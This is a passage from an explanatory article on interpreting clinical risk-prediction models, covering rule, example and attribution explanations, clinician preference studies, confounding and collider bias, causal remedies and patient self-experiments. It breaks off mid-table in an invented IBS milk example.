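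The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To test each possible addition, it generates many altered copies of the patient's record that meet the rule's conditions but vary in everything else, and runs the model on them. The share of copies that keep the original prediction is the rule's precision. The program keeps the best candidate and adds further conditions until the precision is high enough (95% in Ribeiro and colleagues' examples). If several rules pass, it picks the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of possible cases the rule applies to.

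Clear-cut cases tend to get short rules. In a lending example, a credit score of 649 or below was enough on its own for the model to predict a bad loan, but for middling scores the rule also had to include the loan size. A patient close to a hospital's cutoff may likewise get a long rule that fits few other people.

One rule in Brown and colleagues' study had four conditions. The patient's lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, had to be above 1.4 about 20 hours after admission. About five hours later, the breathing rate had to be above 20, the heart rate above 92 and the oxygen setting above 21%. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so any extra oxygen met the last condition.

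The rule's cutoffs describe the model's behavior and apply only in combination. A nurse could easily mistake them for danger limits, but a heart rate of 93 is normal for most adults. The rule also doesn't imply that a patient with a heart rate of 90 is safe. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when a patient fails to meet any one of the conditions, the rule gives no information about what the model will predict.

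### Examples: patients with similar records

Example-based explanations show real cases, usually from the records used to train the model. These may be the patients whose data are closest to the current patient's, or prototypes, which are cases typical of a larger group. Mrs. Hadley's care manager might see three earlier patients with repeated admissions and no follow-up visit, and read what happened to each.

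Imrie and colleagues see several uses for these examples. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can draw them from patients its own doctors remember. If the doctors think the "similar" patients are nothing like the current patient, the model may have a flaw. If the model's predictions for those similar patients were wrong, its prediction for the current patient may be wrong too. However, the reader often cannot tell what makes two patients similar in the model.

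The choice of example patients can also mislead. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, explained a model that predicts from admission notes whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. Their software retrieved the three patients with the most similar notes, but only from those whose outcome matched the prediction, so if the model predicted death, all three had died. A clinician could easily take that as strong evidence for the prediction, although only about one in ten patients in the training records died.

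### Which kinds do clinicians prefer?

Brown and colleagues compared attribution, counterfactual and rule-based explanations in a survey of 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. The model was a neural network similar in purpose to eCARTv5, trained on 284,302 admissions. The researchers altered five real patient records to create synthetic cases, all at high risk. For each case, participants looked at a table of measurements and ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time in random order and could revise their ranking after each.

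Participants also rated their agreement with statements about each explanation, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings, the average number of changed rankings, and the tone of the written comments that were clearly favourable or unfavourable.

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
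| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Participant understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive and negative comments | 15 and 5 | 4 and 15 | 5 and 12 |

Attribution came first on every measure, but its lead was small, and all the average ratings were between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When the team asked again after the five cases, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. The typical explanation changed fewer than one of the five rankings.

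Part of attribution's lead may come from its charts showing more features, which gives people more reasons to change a ranking. The charts showed the five strongest features plus any others that appeared in the competing explanations, for an average of 5.6. The counterfactuals and rules averaged 3.8 features or conditions.

Eighteen of the 39 participants (46%) wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. Thirty of the 39 preferred an attribution that showed only the top few features. Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 before the survey to 1.89 after it, while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0.

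The preference for attribution may not hold for other kinds of data. Hou and Wang asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare four ways of explaining the model that reads admission notes. Fifteen preferred written reasons for and against the prediction, and 12 preferred LIME, an attribution method that here highlighted influential words. Highlights based on the network's internal "attention" weights did badly, and 21 participants complained that they included irrelevant words, such as "of" and "with". Showing similar patients built more trust than either kind of highlighting, but participants ranked it last for use in real care.

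The written reasons were popular partly because they read like a colleague's note. But a separate language model, GPT-4, wrote them after seeing the clinical note and the prediction, so they may be plausible medical arguments that have little to do with how the first model reached its result. The researchers had also checked the examples beforehand to exclude obvious errors, a check that would not happen on a ward.

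In medical imaging, the order is closer to the reverse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found mixed results for attribution, usually shown as a heat map over the scan. Similar cases and counterfactual images had the most consistently positive results. In the strongest study, with 118 participants, counterfactual images beat two kinds of heat map on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. This may be because they show what would have to look different for the prediction to change, rather than just where on the scan the model found something.

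Preferences also vary within a single hospital. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) recruited five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors in Pavia, Italy. Each doctor assessed ten real Covid-19 patients whom a model had assigned to hospital or home, with three explanations for each patient. The first was a SHAP chart. The second, AraucanaXAI, builds a small decision tree around the patient and shows the branch that leads to the prediction, which works much like a rule. The third was a Bayesian network, a transparent model drawn as a diagram of linked factors, which made its own prediction.

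The doctors rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was easy to understand and whether it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both, AraucanaXAI came second and the Bayesian network last. Although the network is a transparent model, one doctor said of it, "I have to take a course on this".

The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time, while the emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%. Each department's percentages are based on 50 choices made by only five people, according to Orłowska's (2024) thesis on the same experiment, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*. She also reports that the emergency doctors rated all three explanations about equally helpful.

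Two of the doctors, who talked through their reasoning as they worked, each spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a tree. The emergency doctor generally preferred SHAP, but he liked the trees because they resembled the flowcharts used in emergency medicine. He complained that in one case SHAP "drags everything to one side in a way too striking". Individual taste probably matters as well as specialty. When Bergomi and colleagues paired doctors from the two departments by years of experience and gave them the same patients, no pair reached even moderate agreement in their ratings.

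The American and Italian studies recorded ratings, rankings and stated agreement, but neither tracked patient outcomes. A doctor can give an explanation a high score for "helps me make a proper decision" and still make a bad decision. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, meaning they differed from what the hospital had done, yet the doctors agreed with 86% of all the predictions. According to Orłowska's breakdown of the 14 disagreements, they rejected 11 of the 50 wrong predictions and 3 of the 50 correct ones. Some of the wrong predictions concerned borderline patients, and nobody asked the doctors for their own decision before they saw the model's, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of this agreement was due to the explanations.

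## Why is a factor that raises predicted risk often the wrong thing to change?

A doctor can correctly read an explanation from a model that predicts well and still draw a harmful conclusion. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from New Zealand, where researchers built a model from the records of more than 400,000 primary care patients to predict cardiovascular disease within five years. For a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure medicine and has a systolic pressure of 120, the model estimates a risk of 11%. If her doctor changes the entry for the medicine from "yes" to "no", the estimate falls to 8%.

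That is no reason to stop her tablets. Doctors prescribe them to people who have had high blood pressure, which itself raises the risk of heart disease. The model had no feature for past high blood pressure, so taking the tablets probably stood in for it.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

A risk model estimates

P(Y | X),

the probability of outcome Y among people with features X. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs a different quantity,

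P(Y | do(A), X),

the probability of Y if someone carries out action A for a person with features X. The "do" means that A happens because somebody intervenes, and not for the reasons that usually lead to it. The effect of the action is then P(Y | do(A), X) minus P(Y | do(not A), X).

The 8% in the New Zealand example is the risk among similar people who did not take the medicine. The woman's own risk if she stopped taking it might well be above 11%, but the model does not estimate that.

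The two quantities are equal if patients received A at random, as in a randomized trial. In ordinary records, they are equal only if the other features in the model account for every confounder, none of those features is a consequence of A, and the way patients entered the data does not depend on both A and the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that developers usually choose features for accuracy, and a set chosen that way will not in general meet these conditions.

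Even researchers misread feature attributions as causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists examples from published papers, such as the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong added assumptions.

Counterfactual explanations may be especially easy to misread. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked members of the public to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some participants were told only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also saw counterfactuals, such as that the prediction would have been higher if the friend had owned an office plant. In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend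 the changes, although they did not rate the features as better predictors of salary. The effect was small but appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people, where a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations reduced recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. Clinicians know more about medicine than the public knows about salaries, so the effect on them could be different.

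### An accurate model with misleading explanations

Real records seldom show which features are causes, so Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients for whom they knew the causes of kidney disease in advance. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 20,000 of these patients to estimate who had the disease, using smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. On 100,000 new simulated patients, the model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80. They then used SHAP to explain the model.

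| Feature | True effect in the simulation | What SHAP showed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | The strongest feature, raising the prediction | Diabetes, which was not in the data, leads to both insulin and kidney disease |
| Smoking | Raises risk by raising blood pressure | The weakest feature | Blood pressure already carries the same information |
| Age | Raises risk | Older patients had lower predictions | The data included only people in hospital |

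Old age and kidney disease both make people more likely to be hospitalized. A young person in hospital may well have kidney disease, while older people are there for many other reasons. The disease is therefore less common among older hospital patients than younger ones, even though aging helps cause it. Statisticians call this collider bias.

The reversed effect of age was a real pattern among these patients, and using it improved the predictions, though a clinician might take it as a sign that the model is faulty. The insulin result is more dangerous because it looks plausible. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of it would be no safer from kidney disease, and their diabetes would probably get worse.

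Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanation methods describe the patterns a model has learned, and cannot extract causes from a model built on correlations. The same applies to transparent models, such as a points table. A doctor can redo every step of the calculation without learning what causes the outcome.

### A common cause behind the feature and the outcome

Mrs. Hadley's missing visit may be like the insulin prescription. In the earlier example, patients with three recent admissions had a predicted risk of 30% if they had no visit booked and 17.5% if they did. Suppose the real difference between these groups is that patients without a visit are much less likely to have a regular doctor:

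| Patients with three recent admissions | No visit booked | Visit booked |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no regular doctor | 75% | 12.5% |
| Readmission risk with no regular doctor | 35% | 35% |
| Readmission risk with a regular doctor | 15% | 15% |
| Readmission risk for the whole group | 30% | 17.5% |

Having a visit booked makes no difference in the second or third row. The groups differ only because they contain different proportions of patients with a regular doctor, which is the confounder. If a care manager booked the visit, Mrs. Hadley's prediction would fall by 12.5 points, but her actual risk would stay the same. The model would still be well calibrated for patients who got their visits in the usual way.

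The visit could equally have a real effect, and the model's 30% and 17.5% would look exactly the same.

### Features that only mark illness

Some features predict risk because they result from an illness, or from a doctor's concern about it. Hospitals usually take blood early in the morning so the results are ready for the ward round. A test at another hour suggests someone was worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) reports that the time of a test order can predict death better than the test result. Delaying the test until morning would not protect the patient.

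Medicines can also be signs of illness. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a transparent model of 30-day readmission, built from the records of 195,901 patients, that adds up the effects of individual features and some pairs of features. One patient had a predicted risk of about 93%, against an average of 9%. The six features that added most to this risk were three drugs used in chemotherapy, two steroids and a drug for nausea. The doses suggested that the patient was receiving aggressive chemotherapy and that the cancer might not be responding well. Stopping the nausea drug would only make the patient feel worse.

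A feature can also be a sign that a patient has seen a doctor. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a diabetes model that rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician who saw the explanation suggested that these patients had probably visited a doctor in the past year and received advice on preventing diabetes. The data fitted this suggestion, since patients in the same age and cholesterol group who had no previous visit were at higher risk than those who had one, although one would expect people who visit doctors to be sicker.

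If the physician is right, seeing a doctor may protect patients, but the nail infection itself does not. Although the explanation pointed to the wrong feature, it helped someone with medical knowledge find a possible action. It also revealed the danger that a program relying on this model might stop preventive care for patients marked as low-risk, although many of them need it because of their age and high cholesterol.

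### Past treatment hidden in the outcome

Caruana and colleagues also describe a well-known example of a misleading risk factor. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

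Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that was keeping these patients alive.

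The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided against using it because nobody could see what else it had learned. It might, for example, have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but let them see and change the weight it gave asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their transparent model on 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 10.9% had died. Asthma again appeared protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest deleting the curve for such a factor or having an expert redraw it, but this works only if someone notices the problem. Removing a feature and retraining the model can also change the curves of correlated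 features.

An invented version with round numbers shows how the error arises. Patients with a certain condition who get pneumonia die 20% of the time without treatment and 5% of the time in intensive care. Doctors know this, so they send all of them to intensive care. Other pneumonia patients die 10% of the time under their usual care. The records then contain

P(death | condition) = 5% and P(death | no condition) = 10%.

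The model learns that the condition halves the risk. If one patient in ten has the condition, the average risk is 9.5%, and an attribution chart would show the condition lowering a patient's risk by 4.5 points. The chart and the prediction are both correct for the hospital as it has been run. But the probability that matters for sending these patients home is

P(death | do(send home), condition) = 20%.

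The new policy would raise deaths from 50 to 200 for every 1,000 patients with the condition. More records from the same hospital could not have shown this in advance, because every patient with the condition had been treated.

Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the unedited pneumonia model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under existing care. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the view that non-causal prediction models are futile or harmful, because such models are meant to estimate how likely an outcome is, not what would change it. This is a fair defense of the prediction, but it does not extend to an explanation that a care manager takes as a list of things to fix.

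Milder versions of the pneumonia problem are common. QRISK3, a successor to the British cardiovascular model QRISK2, helps doctors decide who should start statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the follow-up period, so a person may appear low-risk partly because similar people later took the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues also cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it.

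Routine accuracy checks may not catch the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) notes that doctors may reserve a scarce treatment, such as a ventilator in a pandemic, for patients who are predicted to do well. If patients who are predicted to do poorly then die because they weren't treated, their deaths make the model look accurate.

### Correlated features that share or swap credit

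When two features carry much the same information, a model can predict equally well with either. How much weight each one gets can depend on small details of the data or the algorithm, and has little to do with which one is the cause. In the kidney simulation, smoking's effect was attributed to the high blood pressure that smoking had caused.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom found that, in a model with many features, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from Covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so part of the harm from smoking counted under respiratory disease. Non-smokers with respiratory disease may also have had other causes of it, such as genetic ones, that made Covid-19 more dangerous too. The researchers warned against interpreting the result as causal. Even so, according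 to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'*, measured how much the leading features change between datasets. They built 457 models for nine outcomes, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis, using five American databases, one German and one Japanese. They also varied how they defined each outcome and its patient group. All the models used LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops most features to keep the model small. When two features are closely correlated, LASSO tends to keep only one.

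Models for the same outcome overlapped little in the features they selected. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical features, the highest score for any outcome was 0.18. The most important features overlapped more, with a highest score of 0.44. For heart attack and the most common type of stroke, the top ten features were fairly similar within one database, even under different definitions, but differed between databases.

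The direction of a feature's effect also varied between models. Among features that appeared in at least three models for the same outcome, only 27% to 54%, depending on the outcome, always raised the predicted risk or always lowered it. Yet the models ranked patients only slightly less well in databases other than their own. Two hospitals could therefore have equally good models and give their care managers contradictory advice about the same feature.

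Markus and colleagues tested only LASSO, and other algorithms might be more stable. They also did not measure how much the features would vary between random samples from a single database, so part of the instability may be noise, though noise would mislead someone reading an explanation just as much.

Two ways of explaining the same model can give a feature's contribution opposite signs. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares two rules for dividing credit among three features that work together in a heart disease model trained on 303 patients. An equal split gave cholesterol a contribution of +0.0034, while the paper's own method gave it −0.0044. Both amounts are tiny, and neither is an estimate of what lowering the patient's cholesterol would do.

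### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy is **prediction under intervention**, which estimates the risk under each option, P(Y | do(A), X). Mrs. Hadley's care manager would see both her risk if somebody books the visit and her risk if nobody does.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) lists several ways to do this from ordinary records. One of them, G-computation, holds the confounders fixed and predicts each patient's outcome twice, once as if everyone had received the treatment and once as if nobody had. In the example above, if one in five patients goes home without a visit, a quarter of all patients with three admissions have no regular doctor. Their average risk is 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20% with or without a visit, so the apparent benefit of 12.5 points disappears.

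This worked only because the example included information on who had a regular doctor. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal alternative to ordinary attribution scores, sets out the usual assumptions. For Mrs. Hadley, they would mean the following:

- "A visit" has to be something definite, such as an appointment within seven days with a doctor who has her records.
- The data must include everything that influences both who gets a visit and who returns to hospital.
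- Some patients like her must have had a visit and others not. The invented pneumonia patients fail this test because all of them received intensive care.
- The analysis has to allow for effects on other people. If the clinic is full, her appointment may come at the expense of another patient.

Nobody can check the second assumption from the data alone. Even if all the assumptions hold for the visit, they probably do not hold for the model's other features. Carriero and colleagues note that a model typically meets them for at most one feature, usually the treatment. A causal estimate for the visit would therefore not make the rest of Mrs. Hadley's explanation causal.

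A more modest remedy is to show which treatments are assumed in a forecast. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2022) used records of 18,335 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Its neural network used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and which of 13 common treatments they would receive.

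One study compared two men in their early eighties who had just had heart bypass surgery. Both had a very low predicted risk of death. The first was more likely to get diuretics, which remove excess fluid. The second was much more likely to need a blood transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure, and his hospital stay did turn out to be more complicated. A doctor who saw only his low risk might have watched him less closely, even though the prediction reflected the outcomes of patients who had received a great deal of care.

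The network predicted some treatments well (AUC 0.90 for antibiotics) but others poorly (0.63 for mechanical ventilation). It did not estimate what would happen to the second man without the transfusion. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested the display with clinicians.

Other researchers try to make the explanation itself causal. **Causal recourse** recommends actions, using a diagram of causes and effects to work out what else each action would change. For a patient who loses weight, an ordinary counterfactual might leave blood pressure unchanged, while causal recourse would lower it too because it depends on weight. Tešić and Hahn note that the vast majority of methods for generating counterfactuals ignore such relationships.

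Causal recourse depends on having a correct causal diagram, which Carriero and colleagues say is rarely available for clinical models with many features. *Causal SHAP* (2025), a related method for attribution, infers the diagram from the data. But its algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause, so it could infer the wrong diagram in the kidney simulation, where diabetes was missing from the data.

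The safest support for a recommendation is **a trial of the recommended action**. The model estimates the patient's risk, and the trial measures how much the action reduces it. If trials found that a drug cut the risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it would lower a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 10% risk by 2.5. This assumes that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in both people and that the model estimates their risk without the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues caution that trials are often small and have strict entry criteria, so frail patients with several illnesses may be unlike anyone who took part.

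### Would booking a visit lower Mrs. Hadley's risk?

An outpatient visit might lower a patient's risk of readmission, because a doctor could notice that she is getting worse, correct a mistake in her medicines or arrange help at home. But a model can still associate visits with higher risk. In Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, a small number of recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, while 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients in the second group were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week. These associations don't show how cancelling or adding appointments would change a patient's risk, so a care manager can't use them to decide how many to book.

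The hospital could start by using its existing records to compare patients who left with a visit booked and similar patients who left without one. It would have to adjust for how sick they were, whether they had a regular doctor and transport, and anything else that affected both the booking and the risk.

Timing can also bias the result if the hospital instead compares patients who attended a visit with those who did not. A patient who returned to hospital on day three could not have attended an appointment on day seven, so she would count as having had no visit. Visits would then seem to prevent readmissions even if they had no effect. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) describes this error, known as immortal time bias, as a major source of bias in such data. The hospital can avoid it by grouping patients by what was booked on the day they went home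 and counting readmissions from that day.

A randomized trial would be more convincing. The hospital would take high-risk patients with no visit booked, randomly offer half of them an appointment within seven days, and give the rest usual care. It would then count unplanned readmissions to any hospital within 30 days. The comparison should include everyone in each group, whether or not they attended, because people who keep appointments differ from people who miss them. If the clinic has too few appointments for everyone, drawing lots is also a fair way to allocate them.

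How large the trial must be depends on the size of the effect. If visits cut readmissions from 30% to 17.5%, as predicted, about 180 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A reduction to 25% is probably more realistic and would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent one readmission for every 20 patients offered a visit. Detecting it would take about 1,250 patients in each group.

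Mrs. Hadley's care manager can book the appointment without waiting for the result. An appointment is cheap and unlikely to do harm, and there may be good medical reasons for one that are unrelated to the model. But the care manager should not tell Mrs. Hadley that the visit will lower her risk to 17.5%, or take her off the high-risk list because the prediction fell after the booking.

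## What makes the data behind a prediction hard to read?

Even a care manager who knows that an explanation does not show causes can misread it if the features have obscure names or the screen does not show which average a patient's value was compared with. Data that patients record themselves bring further problems, such as missing entries and symptoms that appear long after their triggers.

### Features prepared for the model

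Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that a model is only as interpretable as its features. Even a simple regression can confuse readers if the screen shows the features in the form the algorithm needs. Many algorithms accept only numbers, so developers split a category into several true-or-false features. They also rescale measurements and fill in missing values with estimates (imputation).

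The table applies the team's advice to some invented entries in Mrs. Hadley's record.

| On the screen | Problem | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| fu_appt_ind = 0 | Only the developers know the code | No follow-up visit booked |
| Lives alone: FALSE | The reader has to turn the statement around | Lives with someone |
| Albumin: −1.3 | The value is on the model's scale | Albumin: 2.9 g/dL |
| Creatinine: 1.0 | The software filled in a missing result | Creatinine: not measured (model assumed 1.0) |
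| Average pulse: 88 | The average hides changes over time | A chart of her pulse |

The last problem came up when the team worked with six clinicians, who averaged 17.5 years of experience, on a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. The clinicians often found the original pulse recording more useful than its average, because an average of 88 could come from a steady pulse or from one that rose from 70 to 130.

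A reader can understand a plainly worded feature and still see no reason for it to matter. Zytek and colleagues found 106 papers that mentioned "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase. Only 30 defined the idea or proposed a way to measure it, and only one tested it on users.

### Child-welfare screeners and the hidden average

The clearest example of these problems comes from outside health care. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A regression model with 461 features estimated each child's chance of removal from home within two years and converted it to a score from 1 to 20. After a practice session, one team of screeners said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

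Sibyl is a tool that shows each feature's SHAP contribution as a bar. Thirteen screeners tried it on made-up data attached to real, anonymized case descriptions. They called the bars helpful in 92% of their 73 case assessments, though the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

Much of the screeners' confusion came from the features. The model included a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, so the display could show a long bar for an age group and almost none for the age itself. In a what-if view, a user could change the age but leave the child in the old age group. The team combined such features into one entry and added up their contributions. The display also seemed to show that two missing parental birth dates made a child safer, which one screener could not believe.

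The word "positive" also caused confusion, because developers use it for a contribution that raises the score, while to screeners it sounds like good news. Sibyl therefore uses the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". These are easier to follow, but "protective" suggests that the factor causes the lower risk, which the model cannot show.

In *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, from MIT News, Zytek describes a further problem. Three past referrals for suspected abuse may lower a child's score, because the average child in the database may have had far more. For a model that adds up weighted features, and if the software treats the features as independent, the SHAP contribution is

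contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value).

Suppose each referral adds half a point to the score and the average child has had five. Relative to that average, three referrals contribute 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1 point. The model still gives this child 1.5 points more than an otherwise identical child with no referrals. A screener who sees three referrals listed as protective may wrongly conclude that the model is broken.

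Mrs. Hadley's three admissions would also appear to lower her risk if her hospital used a model built for a program whose patients average four admissions a year. Showing "3 admissions (program average: 4)" would make the reason clear.

### Exact values and clinical cut-offs

Doctors often think in ranges, such as normal or high blood pressure, while a model may respond to every small change. In *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (Zihni, Cisek and colleagues, 2026), 12 stroke clinicians used SHAP explanations and a tool for trying out different values to assess a model that predicts disability 90 days after a stroke. Eight said exact figures for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood glucose added unnecessary detail and made the model harder to understand. Small changes to these figures visibly altered the SHAP contributions, which the clinicians considered clinically meaningless.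 Six suggested offering a second model that used clinical cut-offs.

The team then trained such a model on records of 3,017 patients from a European stroke registry. They replaced exact values with categories, taking the cut-offs for blood pressure, glucose and cholesterol from American stroke guidelines. Glucose, for example, became "below 60", "60 to 140" or "above 140" mg/dL. The top category for systolic blood pressure started at 180 for patients who received treatment to reopen the blocked artery, and at 220 for those who did not.

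| Treatment | Patients | AUC with exact values | AUC with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to reopen the artery | 512 | 0.820 | 0.802 |
| Clot-dissolving drug | 1,981 | 0.807 | 0.785 |
| Clot removal, with or without the drug | 524 | 0.812 | 0.797 |

The drop was statistically significant only in the drug group, where the share of patients with poor outcomes whom the model identified fell from about 39% to 32%. Zihni and colleagues conclude that categories are a viable choice. However, the AUC fell nearly as much in the other two groups. Those groups were only about a quarter of the size, so the lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence that categories don't worsen the model's performance.

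With the categories, glucose also dropped out of the top features in the explanations, while diabetes and high blood fats became more prominent. The cut-off puts glucose levels of 139 and 141 in different categories, but 61 and 139 in the same one. Clinicians have not yet compared the two versions, so nobody knows whether the new explanations are clear enough to justify the lost accuracy.

A hospital could instead keep the exact values in the model and show the guideline range beside each one. This would not affect accuracy, but small changes in a value would still alter the contributions.

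### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Even a clear and accurate explanation can mislead people about what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 200 members of the UK public, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression model and half saw explanations of a decision tree, both of which classified people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. With these models, the researchers could be sure that the explanations were faithful.

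Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changed as two features varied
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree

For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For example, one statement that could not be judged from the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed only how important these features were, not whether they raised or lowered the risk.

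People did well on the first statement with the map (85% correct) and the bar chart (68%), but less well with the counterfactual (53%) and the full model (50%). On the second statement, they did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. People understood the map and the bar chart best, but these were also among the explanations they most often over-interpreted.

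Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were no better at noticing what was missing. With the bar chart and the full model, participants who wrongly thought they had found an answer were significantly more confident than those who realized there was none.

The test may exaggerate the problem, because people expect a survey question to have an answer in the material. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight questions, although it was the correct answer to four. Clinicians might also be more cautious than the participants. But a care manager who sees a chart ranking "outpatient visits" as an important feature could easily make the same mistake and assume that more visits mean lower risk.

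Xuan and colleagues doubt that developers can list everything an explanation leaves out. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and a feature-importance chart, but did not test this.

### Noise and gaps in patients' own records

Patient apps often rely on what people record at home. Hsueh and colleagues point out that people misreport what they eat and wear their sensors incorrectly. Food diaries for irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) are an example. IBS causes bouts of abdominal pain with diarrhea or constipation, although medical tests are normal. Certain foods often trigger the symptoms, but they differ from person to person. In *TummyTrials*, Karkar, Schroeder and colleagues (2017) describe how diaries often lack meal times, ingredients or symptom severity. Doctors get no formal training in reading them and often disagree about what they show.

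Data can still be hard to read when they are recorded better. The American College of Gastroenterology's *Electronic Food and Symptom Diaries are Feasible and Usable Data Collection Tools* describes a test of a diary app with 11 IBS patients. The patients recorded every meal for two weeks and rated four symptoms four times a day. The researchers found at least one strong association between a nutrient and a symptom for 73% of them.

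Testing many associations can easily produce some by chance. If an app compared ten nutrients with four symptoms, it would make 40 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about two would look significant even if food had no effect. If the comparisons were independent, a patient would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

A diary also cannot show which of two linked things caused the other. Karkar (2020), in *Designing Personal Health Technologies for Translating Population-Level Evidence into Personal Understanding*, gives the example of someone who sleeps badly on days with more caffeine. The caffeine may be keeping them awake, or they may be drinking more of it because they are tired.

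### How a self-experiment works

Karkar's dissertation describes a remedy that he and his colleagues first published in *A framework for self-experimentation in personalized health* (2015). A person uses a diary to identify a suspected cause, then tests it on themselves in a small randomized trial. Randomizing days in this trial serves the same purpose as randomizing patients in an ordinary one.

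Suppose Mrs. Hadley also has IBS and suspects that milk makes her bloated.

1. **Choose one question.** She asks whether milk at breakfast makes her bloating worse that morning. Testing several foods at once would make the result hard to interpret.
2. **Decide what to change and what to measure.** She will have the same cereal every day, with either ordinary or lactose-free milk, and rate her worst bloating from 1 to 7.
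3. **Alternate the conditions at random.** An app draws four days for each kind of milk. If she chose the days herself, she might avoid ordinary milk whenever she already felt unwell.
4. **Allow for lag.** She has to record symptoms when the milk would be expected to cause them, and one day's milk must not affect the next day's score.
5. **Analyze her results alone.** She compares her scores on the two kinds of day, then decides whether the difference is convincing enough to change her diet.

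Her invented results are as follows:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
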